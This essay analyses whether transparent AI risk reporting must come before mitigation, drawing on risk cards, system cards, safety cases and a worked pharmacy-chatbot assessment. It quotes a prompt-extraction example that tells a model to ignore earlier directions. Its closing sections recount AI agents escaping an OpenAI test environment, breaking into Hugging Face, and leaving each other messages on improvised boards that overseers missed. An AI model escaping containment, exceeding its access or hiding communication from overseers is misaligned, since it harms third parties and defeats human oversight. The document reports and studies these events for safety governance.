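# Transparent risk reporting as a first step in AI safety: the arguments for and against

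## The claim and the documents it concerns

Risk reporting in artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of writing an account of what could go wrong with a model, or a product built on one, and letting other people read the account. Companies that build language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate more of it) commonly publish such reports when they release a new model, and a few governments have begun to require them. The practice is based on the belief that reporting comes first and remedies follow.

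*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) states that belief concisely. The paper proposes a standard form for recording the risks of language models, with one card for each risk. Near the end, it warns that developers could treat any reporting standard as a box-ticking exercise and feel absolved once they had filled it in. It therefore states that "documentation != mitigation", where "!=" means "is not equal to", and insists that a list of risks should not replace efforts to reduce them. Despite this limitation, it calls transparent reporting "a valuable first step in understanding risks before they can be tackled".

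Read literally, the sentence makes reporting a first step in *understanding*, and places understanding before action. It leaves open whether action has to wait for the report, though the words "before they can be tackled" suggest that it does. Elsewhere the paper makes a weaker claim. It calls a shared awareness of possible failures a "point of departure" for later mitigation work, and good assessment a path to reducing harm, which allows for other paths. The paper supports its claim by comparing risk reporting to industrial audits, in which companies employ auditors to expose problems and recommend repairs, even where the repairs fall outside the auditor's job. It reports no trial of whether risk cards reduce harm.

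### Hazard, harm, risk and mitigation

A hazard is a possible source of damage, a harm is the damage done, and a risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In one example from Derczynski and colleagues, a swimming pool is the hazard, and the harm occurs when a non-swimmer drowns in the deep end. The size of the risk depends on the surroundings. A pool in an open garden beside a nursery poses a far greater risk than one behind a locked gate, even if the pools are otherwise identical.

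Mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. At a swimming pool, a fence or a lifeguard is mitigation, but a note of the pool's depth in the owner's logbook is not. A depth sign at the water's edge is harder to classify, because it only describes the pool but may prevent a drowning if somebody reads it and stays out. Much of the disagreement about risk reporting is about how often documents prevent harm as the sign can, rather than only recording information.

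A language model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods is a hazard, and harm occurs when a reader believes one and acts on it. Derczynski and colleagues suggest that the same model, with the same tendency, may pose a high risk when a user asks for political information and a low risk when a novelist wants help with a plot. A developer could mitigate the risk by making the model draw its answers about elections from a checked source, but publishing the model's error rate does not by itself reduce its errors.

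Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* reviews the science of AI risk for governments, define risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. They describe mitigation more narrowly, as putting controls in place to reduce "identified risks". On that wording, nobody could mitigate a risk without first identifying it, which would settle part of the dispute about reporting by definition. The wider definition avoids this and better fits their own material, since they say the mitigation methods they list can also reduce some unexpected risks.

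### The kinds of risk documentation

Risk documentation means any structured written account of a model's risks, published or not. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for the Washington non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, found 37 proposed methods for documenting AI data, models, systems and processes. Seven kinds of document matter most to the argument about reporting.

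| Kind of document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Description, or argument for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet (2018) | The people who create a dataset | People who train or test models on the data; also policymakers and people whose data it contains | Description only |
| Model card (2019) | The model's developer | Organisations choosing a model, engineers adapting it, policymakers | Description only |
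| System card | The developer of the product | Customers, researchers, officials | Mainly description: test results and known limits |
| Risk card (2023) | Anyone with evidence of the risk | Auditors, developers, testers, policymakers, the public | Description only, of one risk and no particular model |
| Company risk report | The company that trains the model | The public, often with redactions; outside reviewers | Argument about the overall level of risk and whether it is worth taking |
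| Incident report | The developer, or others who learn of the incident | Regulators, other developers, users of incident databases | Description of a failure or misuse that has already happened |
| Safety case | Usually the developer | The developer's own decision-makers, regulators | Argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use |

The datasheet takes its name from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet of operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), which first circulated in 2018, proposed the same for the data behind AI models. One of its motivating cases was a set of three commercial programs for classifying people by gender. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but error rates for darker-skinned women reached 33%. A customer who saw only an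 average accuracy figure would have missed this difference. Gebru and colleagues also wrote that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors extended the idea from data to models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which appeared at a conference the following year. They wanted people to compare candidate models on fairness and inclusion as well as on the usual performance measures, with results broken down by group. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, points out that the original guidance predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. A developer who has tested whether a model can help with a cyberattack must therefore decide where on the card to report the result.

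A system card covers the product as well as its model, so it can describe content filters, the user interface and any tools the model can use. Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. Google called its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card, and OpenAI called its document for GPT-5 a system card. Bengio and colleagues treat the two together, as documents in which developers publish pre-release test results and basic facts about training and limitations.

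Risk cards differ from all of these because each card covers a risk rather than a model. Derczynski and colleagues thought that published lists of AI harms were too broad for assessing any one application, and that model cards were too narrow, because many models share the same risk. A card on hate speech describes what to look for and who might suffer, but finding out whether a particular chatbot produces hate speech takes a separate assessment. The 2023 passage was therefore written with a shared library of risks in mind, which is quite different from a company's account of its own product. The claim is phrased in terms of transparent reporting in general, so it is fair to apply it to system cards and company risk reports, but evidence about one format may not carry over to another.

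The last column of the table distinguishes reporting a risk from arguing that it is acceptable. Suppose testers extract dangerous instructions from a model in 3 of 1,000 attempts. A model card need only include that figure. A safety case must also include an argument that 3 in 1,000 is tolerable, given who can use the model and what other barriers exist, and a regulator can reject that argument. Bengio and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context, and they note that developers or regulators can base a deployment decision on it.

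Company risk reports are similar to safety cases but not the same. The clearest example comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has required the company to publish Risk Reports since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. In these reports, Anthropic commits to explaining how its models' capabilities, the specific threats they might pose, and the mitigations in force fit together, assessing the overall level of risk, and giving its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify that risk. A company could conclude that the benefits justify the risk while conceding that the risk is considerable, which a safety case does not allow. The policy does recommend that all frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models,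 make a strong argument for safety once their models reach certain capabilities. But Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

In five of the table's seven rows, the writer is the party that built the thing described, and that party usually has something to lose from an unflattering account. Derczynski and colleagues say that an organisation assessing the risks of its own model has an intrinsic conflict of interest. They think standard formats and openness about method can ease the conflict but cannot remove it.

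### Documentation, transparency and accountability

Documentation means that a record exists, transparency means that outsiders can read it, and accountability means that someone must answer for what it shows. Writers on AI policy often conflate the three. The phrase "transparent reporting" makes this easier because it covers the first two and suggests the third.

Winecoff and Bogen observe that a company may document a system completely without making the information available to people with an interest in it. They add that the documents a company does publish may omit the most relevant details, even when its internal files contain them. Bengio and colleagues describe one kind of internal document, the risk register, as relatively common in many industries. It lists risks, with a priority, a responsible person and a mitigation plan for each. A well-kept register may lead a company to fix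 many problems even if no one outside reads it. Publication also does not guarantee that readers can use the documents. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of the technical reports on GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which can run past 50 pages of dense technical language. Such reports are valuable to AI researchers but may be out of reach for almost everyone else.

Winecoff and Bogen also note that "documentation" can mean either the finished document or the process of producing it. Reporting could reduce risk through either one. An engineer who has to write down a model's failures may decide to fix one of them, even if nobody reads the document. A customer may also decide against the product after reading about its failures, whether or not the engineer learned anything from writing them down.

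*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, treats transparency as valuable chiefly because it allows people to realise other values. It describes documentation as "necessary but not sufficient for accountability". Documentation helps most where a law, a standard or a social expectation requires an evaluator or auditor to review it, and where a bad finding has consequences, such as limiting a system's authority to make automated decisions or taking it offline. The admission that documentation is not enough carries some weight because Chmielinski and colleagues strongly support it, and want it to be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells an AI system.

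The claim concerns only accountability, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about safety. An engineer who quietly repairs a fault reduces a risk without answering to anyone, so it would take a further argument to show that documentation is necessary for reducing risk.

Anthropic's Risk Reports provide a written record, public access and accountability to different degrees. The record exists, and outsiders can read it except where redactions protect sensitive details, such as training methods and the organisations the company works with. To provide accountability, the company aims to submit the reports to credible, independent reviewers. Since version 3.2 of the policy, dated April 29, 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, can request an external review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes. These are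 real checks, but Anthropic placed them on itself under a policy it describes as voluntary. Disclosure laws, such as those in California and the European Union, impose duties from outside.

Risk cards are public by design. Derczynski and colleagues hoped that ordinary people would use them to challenge developers' assumptions and to demand safeguards or restitution, but the format does not oblige developers to reply.

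### Two readings of "first step", and an objection

A documentation-led approach to AI safety first or mainly requires developers to record and disclose risks, rather than to reduce them to a set level. Its defenders may be making either of two claims. The necessity claim is that nobody can reduce a risk until someone has transparently reported it. The usefulness claim is that transparent reporting makes people more likely to reduce a risk, or more effective when they try. A person can accept the usefulness claim and reject the necessity claim. The 2023 passage contains support for both, since "valuable" suggests usefulness and "before they can be tackled" suggests necessity.

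The substitution objection is that reporting displaces mitigation, by using up its resources or by making it seem unnecessary. Derczynski and colleagues anticipated the second possibility when they worried about box-ticking. The objection is compatible with the necessity claim, because developers might be unable to act without a report and still do too little after writing one. But it conflicts with the usefulness claim, at least when both concern the same developer and the same risk.

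## How a language model risk card is written and used

Derczynski and colleagues provide a blank risk card, a starter set of completed cards in English, and a procedure for testing a model against them. These are for anyone who has to judge whether a language model is fit for a particular job. The procedure matters as much as the form because a card alone contains no findings about any product.

### Why taxonomies and model cards were not enough

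Researchers had classified the harms of language models well before 2023. A taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and co-authors sorts 21 harms into six areas, and another by Renee Shelby and co-authors sorts 20 into five. Derczynski and colleagues found these lists too broad, since some harms arise only in certain settings or with certain models. A company building a translation app would find both toxic language and damage to the creative economy on Weidinger's list, but it would still have to work out which of these its app might cause and what to type into the app to find out.

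Model cards have the opposite fault: if the same trick works on ten models, ten teams have to discover and describe it separately.

Benchmarks and red-teaming, the existing ways of testing models, both had weaknesses. A benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a common scoring method, usually measures one kind of failure, and it becomes less useful as language changes and developers learn what it contains. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, can cover a wider range of failures but may produce unsorted results. Derczynski and colleagues cite a large collection of attacks compiled by Deep Ganguli and co-authors, which doesn't sort the attacks into categories and includes far more attempts at some behaviours than at others.

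Four principles follow from these complaints. Risk cards are risk-centred, which allows people to reuse a card across models and compare the results. They are participatory, in that anyone may add or edit one, so that universities and companies are not the only ones deciding which risks deserve attention. They are dynamic, so contributors can split, merge or retire cards as models change. They are qualitative, because people interpret the model's output and use automatic scoring only as a complement.

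### The card, field by field

One of the paper's two worked examples concerns prompt extraction. A company that builds a product on a language model often gives the model written instructions that users never see. In December 2022, someone got a model to recite such instructions by asking for them. The card based on that incident has eight fields.

| Field | Entry on the prompt extraction card |
|---|---|
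| Title | Prompt extraction |
| Description | The model reveals proprietary information about its prompt or configuration |
| Categorisation | W2.2, S5.1 |
| Harm types | Developer–social, developer–financial, provider–legal |
| Harm references | A 2022 article by Sean Wang and a post on Twitter |
| Actions required for harm | An outsider extracts the information, realises what it is, and acts on it |
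| Sample prompt and output | A request to ignore earlier directions and return the first 50 words of the prompt, with the model's reply |
| Notes | Blank |

The title and description define what the card covers. This one covers proprietary information about the model's set-up, so a chatbot revealing a customer's address would belong on a different card.

The codes place the risk in the two taxonomies. W2.2 is Weidinger's entry for correctly inferring private information, and S5.1 is Shelby's for information harms. An assessor can use the codes to filter a large library, but choosing them takes judgement. Weidinger's next entry, W2.3, covers leaks of sensitive information and seems to fit a stolen business secret at least as well. The paper's other example, a card for hate speech, has the code for stereotyping, but its accompanying text classifies the risk as demeaning social groups. An assessor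 who filters by code could therefore miss a relevant card.

The harm field pairs a group of people with a type of harm. Derczynski and colleagues name five groups:

- model providers, who answer for the models they give others access to and whose reputation may suffer;
- developers, who may have to read and store harmful material in the course of their work;
- consumers, who read the output, whether directly or in something like a screenshot;
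- publishers, who share it;
- external groups whom the text describes, and who may not even know that it exists.

The paper takes five of its six types of harm from Shelby and adds legal harm.

| Type of harm | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping a group or erasing its experience |
| Allocative | Unjust distribution of resources or opportunities |
| Quality-of-service | A system that fails more often for people of some identities |
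| Inter- and intrapersonal | Damage to relations between people or communities, including violations of privacy |
| Social and societal | Effects that build up through repeated use, such as electoral manipulation |
| Legal | Output that is illegal to produce or possess in some places, such as blasphemy |

The victims on the prompt extraction card are all businesses. The developer could lose reputation and money, and the provider could face legal action. "Financial" is not among the six types, and neither is "psychological", which appears on the hate speech card. The fixed vocabulary was supposed to make cards easy to find and compare, but both of its inventors' example cards use terms outside it.

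Every card also needs a credible citation or a realistic scenario that shows how the risk causes harm. Derczynski and colleagues encourage peer-reviewed evidence but don't require it, so that people can report risks nobody has documented before. The prompt extraction card uses this flexibility by citing an episode that Wang describes. According to the paper, nothing of value leaked in that episode, so the citation shows that extraction is possible but not how it causes harm.

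Elsewhere the paper is stricter, advising that a card may be unnecessary where there is no clear evidence of harm. Its starter set leaves out risks that the literature mentions but does not substantiate. This keeps speculation out of the library, but it also means that some dangers will get a card only after they have hurt somebody, which is a drawback because the cards are meant to come before the remedy.

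A later project shows that requiring evidence of a risk can mislead. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drafts risk cards by searching published material for evidence that a given risk applies to a given use. In one test, the program received an anonymous description of a tool for forecasting house prices. It found articles about accurate forecasting models and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk of poor performance. The description came from the case of Zillow, an American property company that closed its home-buying division after its price predictions proved inaccurate. Tirupathi and colleagues concede that a risk with no history or literature may be the most important one to flag.

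The field listing the actions required for harm is the most useful one to an engineer. Prompt extraction does damage only if an outsider obtains the text, recognises it as the real prompt and then exploits it. A developer can prevent one of these steps, for instance by keeping anything valuable out of the prompt. Hate speech, by contrast, can hurt people as soon as they read it, although the publisher is at risk only after publishing it without a disavowal.

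The sample exchange should be real where possible. On this card, Derczynski and colleagues changed the name of the company that had trained the model. They advise against identifying the model on any card, because models change quickly and old outputs soon stop being representative, and because anonymity makes the examples a little harder to misuse. The notes field is for anything else, such as the reference to a survey of datasets on the hate speech card.

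Duplicate cards are usually unnecessary, but the paper allows several cards on one harm if they express different points of view. It also allows both a broad card on hate speech and a narrower one on misogyny.

### An assessment, step by step

In a hypothetical deployment, a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about over-the-counter medicines. The chain rents access to another company's model and writes its own instructions for it.

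The assessors **define the deployment** by writing down what the system does, which model version and settings it uses, and how they will access it. In this case, customers type a question in English into a box on a pharmacy product page and get a short answer. The assessors test through the same box because the model might behave differently without the pharmacy's instructions.

Derczynski and colleagues suggest that assessors select cards by asking who the users are, what they expect, how public the output will be and who is liable if something goes wrong. The pharmacy's assessors keep the cards on quack medicine, bad medical advice and prompt extraction. They drop the card on astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support, because the chatbot answers one customer at a time and publishes nothing. If the intended use is unknown, the paper allows assessors to work through the whole set. Assessors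 need to select carefully because they will not look for risks whose cards they have dropped.

**Choosing the assessors.** Assessors need enough knowledge to recognise a bad answer. For example, people from a stereotyped group are the best judges of which stereotypes hurt them and how. The paper also recommends recording the assessors' backgrounds, deciding how long they will spend on each card, and keeping them as separate as possible from the company that provides the model. The pharmacy recruits two outside pharmacists and a patient with a long-term illness.

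To probe the model, the assessors agree on a strategy for each card and then try by hand to provoke the behaviour it describes. They treat the sample prompts as starting points, because they may well fail on a different model. They can rephrase a question, repeat it several times, change the settings, or hide it in a poem or a data file. The pharmacists ask whether homeopathic drops will cure a child's ear infection. Later they ask again, first posing as a frightened parent at midnight and then halfway through a conversation about sun cream.

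The assessors record every attempt, including those that fail to provoke a bad answer. Suppose the chatbot recommends the drops in 6 of 80 attempts. If the assessors recorded only those 6, a reader could not tell whether they came from a handful of attempts or from thousands. Even the full record does not show how often ordinary customers would get this advice, because the assessors were trying to elicit it.

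**Compile a report.** It states who carried out the assessment, when and how, and gives the main findings.

The pharmacists add their successful prompts to the public card on quack medicine. If they had found a problem that no card described, they could have written a new card for it.

This process is slow, but Derczynski and colleagues defend it because automatic detectors miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. The detectors also work best in the few languages with plenty of data, and they go out of date. Some treated the word "toot" as profane, which became a problem when people applied them to Mastodon, a social network where users called their posts toots. Derczynski and colleagues also argue that assessors who see only a score stop learning how the model fails, and that an outdated test keeps producing scores that look just as trustworthy as before.

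Human assessors disagree with each other, a weakness that the paper does not discuss. Tirupathi and colleagues had three experts check 50 of their program's results, answering questions such as whether a piece of text was relevant to a risk. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 72% of the time on average. Judging a chatbot's replies is a different task and may be easier, but a pharmacy that hired three other assessors might well get a somewhat different report.

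### No field for the remedy

The card has no field for a mitigation, the person responsible or a deadline, and none of the steps above requires them. The pharmacy ends up with a record of 6 bad answers. It could then block questions about children, have a pharmacist approve the answers, or launch the chatbot as it is, and any of these would follow the procedure. A risk register of the kind that Bengio and colleagues describe, with an owner and a plan for each entry, would at least show if nobody had taken responsibility for the problem.

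Some of these gaps follow from the design. Because a card is not tied to a particular product, the employee responsible for fixing a problem and the deadline would have to go in the assessment report. But if a way of making models misbehave is worth sharing across products, a way of stopping them probably is too, and a card could easily list known mitigations and how well they have worked.

Two later formats do cover mitigations as well as risks. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) proposed a report on a whole AI system for corporate buyers and regulators. The report opens with a summary and a description of the system. The central section covers nine categories of risk, from privacy and security to long-term and existential risk, and a table shows which apply and whether the developer has provided any mitigation. Further sections cover test results and compliance with eight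 laws and standards.

The five profiles draw on public information and cover Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. Because the vendors weren't involved, the profiles could include unflattering facts that a company might omit, but not information that only the company had.

The mitigation column shows only whether the developer has done something about a risk, so a filter that stops nearly everything gets the same mark as one that stops very little. Sherman and Eisenberg acknowledge that most mitigations are difficult to evaluate and warn readers not to confuse reducing a risk with eliminating it. They also point out that yes-or-no entries give a remote danger the same weight as an immediate one.

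In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built a tool that drafts the risk report for a particular model. They drew two requirements from eight earlier papers on documentation, which were that the report should cover different types of risk and state the model's intended uses. In design sessions, 16 AI developers also asked for mitigation strategies and wanted the risks listed in order of priority and illustrated with examples from real applications.

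The tool starts from a description of the model. It finds the most similar models that have published risk sections, and it finds related cases in a public database of AI incidents. A language model rewrites the risks from both sources in a standard form. The tool then produces four likely uses of the model and matches risks to each. Risks rank higher if they affect more uses or have already caused harm. The tool also takes mitigations from the similar model cards and attaches each to the risks it addresses. Rao and colleagues say the 2023 risk cards lack mitigations and priorities, among other shortcomings. Most participants in their user studies preferred the new reports to ordinary model cards.

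The suggested mitigations are only as good as their sources. For the risk that a model loses users' trust by making inappropriate suggestions, the sample mitigation is to filter out inappropriate suggestions, which gives a developer only a basic starting point. The tool does not test whether a mitigation taken from these sources works on the new model. It can also list risks that don't exist. It once listed the creation of misleading images as a risk for a model that could only describe images. Rao and colleagues expect developers to correct the drafts.

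Neither proposal describes a field for a responsible person or a deadline. Later formats do not always include mitigations. For example, the cards that Tirupathi and colleagues generate contain a use, its risks and the supporting evidence, but no guidance on what to do next.

### Costs, upkeep and later use

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged that testing by hand costs money that small companies and laboratories might not have. It also exposes assessors to harmful text for hours at a time, and they admitted that no precaution removes all of the strain. They intended shared cards to spread some of this labour.

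The paper also raises a concern about responsibility, because one company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may build it into a product, as the pharmacy did with its chatbot. The paper does not settle which of them should carry out the assessment. It says only that models with many users, or with uses in risky areas such as mental health and law, need careful documentation of their risks.

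Nobody owns a risk, so nobody is obliged to keep its card up to date. Derczynski and colleagues put the cards in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and gave up their rights over them. They recognised that the collection would grow only if enough people took an interest.

Ecosyste.ms' *Language Model Risk Cards*, a record from March 2025, shows that the cards' GitHub repository was last changed in May 2024. Thirty users had bookmarked it, eight had made copies and there were no open queries. People can use the cards without leaving a trace on GitHub, so these numbers do not measure how many assessments took place. They do suggest that the participatory and dynamic library of the 2023 paper had become largely inactive within about two years.

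The cards have been used more actively in garak, a free program for testing language models, maintained by the chip company NVIDIA and volunteers. Its documentation includes automated tests based on eight of the cards, including those on bullying, slurs and quack medicine, and each test links to the original card. This adoption is not quite independent, since DEF CON's *Garak*, a programme entry from the hacker conference, lists Leon Derczynski as the tool's presenter and links to a copy under his GitHub account.

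Automation partly solves the problems of cost and strain, but it loses much of what the paper valued in human assessment. To detect a model that presents itself as a person, garak searches for first-person pronouns, so a chatbot that replied "I am a computer program" would presumably fail. The test for quack medicine consists of one question about one unproven treatment, and garak checks the answer for keywords, so the pharmacy could run the test quickly but would learn nothing from it about the ear drops.

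## Whether a risk must be documented before it can be reduced

The pharmacy chain learned about the homeopathic ear drops because its assessors tested the chatbot and wrote down the answers. It could instead have reduced the risk without documenting it, by blocking every question about children before launch. No parent would then have received the bad advice, even if nobody knew the chatbot was prone to giving it. But this would also have blocked all the good answers about children's medicines, so testing may well have been the better choice.

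### The case in five premises

Derczynski and colleagues do not spell out why reporting should come first. A full argument needs something like these premises:

1. Someone able to act must first know of the risk.
2. A structured record reveals risks that informal knowledge misses.
3. Publication reaches people who can act and would not otherwise know.
4. Some of those people act.
5. Reporting displaces less mitigation than it brings about.

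The usefulness claim needs only some of the five premises. It needs either premise 2 or premise 3, because a report can work through its writers or its readers. It also needs premise 4, widened to include people inside the company, because somebody has to act on the knowledge. In place of premise 1, it needs only the modest assumption that people who know about a risk are more likely to reduce it.

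Premise 5 is easy to forget. Suppose a safety team spends a month on a report, and readers' complaints lead the company to fix three faults. If the team would otherwise have fixed four faults of the same kind that month, the product is less safe than it would have been without the report.

The necessity claim does not need premises 4 and 5, because a report could be necessary and still lead nobody to act. However, it needs premise 1 to hold without exception, and it needs much stronger versions of premises 2 and 3. It would have to be true that nobody could learn of a risk except from a structured record, and that nobody able to act could learn of it until the record was public.

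The claim that a risk must be publicly documented before it can be reduced is doubtful even before considering the evidence, because whoever writes the report must already know about the risk. Developers write most of these reports about their own models, and they are usually the people best placed to change those models. When they publish, someone able to act already knows about the risk. Publication could be necessary only where the writer cannot fix the problem and has no private way to reach the people who can.

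A single risk that someone reduced without a public report is enough to refute the claim that reporting is necessary. Thousands of such cases might not refute the claim that it is useful, just as aspirin can be useful even though most headaches go away without it. The necessity claim is worth testing even if Derczynski and colleagues did not intend it, because some people in politics hold a version of it when they argue that governments should not regulate AI until somebody has documented the harm.

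### Precautions against unknown risks

Some precautions reduce risks that nobody has documented. A fence round a swimming pool keeps out dogs as well as toddlers, even if the owner only thought about toddlers. AI developers have similar precautions, such as limiting who may use a model, releasing it in stages, or pausing work on it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a staged release. The company had concluded that its new model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, and to more defenders later. OpenAI was guarding against a particular danger, but restricting access also limits the damage from undiscovered faults, because fewer people can stumble on them and the company can quickly withdraw access from a small group.

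A pause can be even less specific. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then went through the paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Derczynski and colleagues put understanding before action, but here OpenAI acted first and needed the detailed assessments only to lift the pause.

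A defender of premise 1 could fairly reply that OpenAI knew some of these runs might be unsafe, since people rarely try to contain something without some idea that it is dangerous. But a suspicion this vague isn't enough to fill in a risk card. Premise 1 still holds if a vague suspicion counts as knowledge, but then it doesn't support the necessity claim.

General precautions have two serious weaknesses. The first is that they are burdensome. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored, and warned users that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The second is that companies may abandon burdensome precautions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability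 to control them.

Broad precautions also have gaps. OpenAI had restricted its test environment's access to the internet before the July intrusion, and the agents got out anyway. A developer who knows which dangers are real can replace a broad precaution with a narrower, less burdensome one and look for gaps in its safeguards. This is a good argument for documenting risks, but it supports only the claim that documentation is useful.

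### Faults fixed in private

In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. Users found that it sometimes adopted an aggressive persona and threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that Microsoft concentrated on patching the problems and moving on, and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Microsoft was therefore able to make the patches without publishing a report, though the paper does not measure how well they worked.

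Users had complained in public, so the example is not a perfectly private one. Casper and colleagues also criticise Microsoft for keeping to itself the technical and institutional choices behind the chatbot's behaviour, which other researchers could have learned from. The episode counts against the claim that reporting is necessary, since Microsoft could repair its own product without a report. It also supports the claim that reporting is useful, since a competitor about to make the same mistake would have benefited from one.

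In computer security, people often deliberately fix a flaw before publishing it. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment used previously unknown flaws in a program called Artifactory. OpenAI reported the flaws privately to the program's developer, JFrog, and worked with it to reproduce them and check the patches. Publishing the technical details first would have increased the risk, because attackers could have used them against Artifactory's other customers before a patch was available.

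JFrog did need some account of the flaws from OpenAI, and large organisations can hardly coordinate repairs without writing things down. One could therefore make a weaker claim, about documentation rather than transparency, that someone must record a fault before it can be fixed. This is plausible for problems that involve several companies or teams, but an engineer who notices a wrong setting can correct it without recording it first.

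### The precautionary principle

The 2023 paper contains a third reason to doubt that a risk must be documented before it can be reduced. In their introduction, Derczynski and colleagues mention the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to restrict something before science has established how dangerous it is. They describe it as one possible strategy when a risk is unknown or its impact is uncertain, and cite a 2010 ruling of the European Court of Justice.

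The precautionary principle lets a regulator act without proof, even when nobody can estimate how likely or how serious the harm would be, but the regulator still has to name the suspected danger to restrict anything. If people had to fill in a card before they could tackle a risk, they could do nothing about the undocumented risks that the starter set leaves out, and those are the risks for which the introduction recommends precaution as an option.

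OpenAI followed much the same logic with Astra. In August 2026, the company had only "preliminary evidence" that the model might reach the Critical level, the highest category of cybersecurity danger in its safety policy. It still applied its strictest security requirements and delayed much of the work on Astra until that work could meet them. By September 1, the company had concluded from further tests that Astra did reach that level. Acting before those tests would have lost OpenAI some weeks of work if the suspicion had been wrong, but waiting for them would have meant spending those weeks developing a very capable hacking system under weaker controls.

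### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies published accounts of what followed, so readers can check which steps depended on a public report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10–13 | The agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and extend their access |
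| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, having already closed the flaws that let the attacker in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity with the intrusion and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly admits that its models were responsible |
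| July 23–25 | OpenAI reports the work involving the main model's family shut down, then stops all training and use of that model |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* independently confirms that five days passed between the victim's disclosure and OpenAI's admission. The only source for the dates of events inside OpenAI is the company itself.

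Hugging Face did not need to publish anything or get help from OpenAI to contain the intrusion into its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company explained that its own monitoring had caught the intrusion and that it had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. By the time it published, it had removed the attacker and replaced the affected credentials, though it still did not know which model had powered the attack. It did need records, but these were its own activity logs.

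**Discovery at OpenAI.** OpenAI, the only company able to switch the agents off, responded to the disclosure within a day. But Hugging Face could not name the model behind the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents kept exploiting its internal systems until July 19, when its monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at that point.

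They made the connection the next day, through a private exchange. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The public disclosure may have saved time, since OpenAI already knew there had been an incident, but finding the credentials was reason enough to contact Hugging Face.

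OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that Hugging Face had already begun containment when the two companies' teams made contact. OpenAI had also begun containment before the announcement. On July 20, it blocked the test that had led to the intrusion and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to leave messages for each other.

The two-week training pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI has not said when it began, but it ended before the technical report came out. It is also unclear to what extent the intrusion caused the pause. OpenAI's announcement also cites the early evidence about Astra, which played no part in the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

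None of the measures that stopped the attack or tightened OpenAI's research environment depended on a published report, but some other people did need one. Hugging Face recommended that its users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, and only the users could do the checking. Emails might have reached them too, but a public notice also reached people whose addresses were out of date. Outsiders also needed published information to judge OpenAI's response. On August 18, Forlini wrote that it was difficult to say whether the new security measures were adequate without the details that OpenAI had yet to publish.

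OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the August 26 report, describes what happened at the company before the intrusion. In late May, a team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, the company opened a security incident after heavy activity by agents had knocked out an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which inadvertently wiped the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand why messages between agents mattered. By July 8, the agents had made a new board, which they used during the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and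 failed to act on them.
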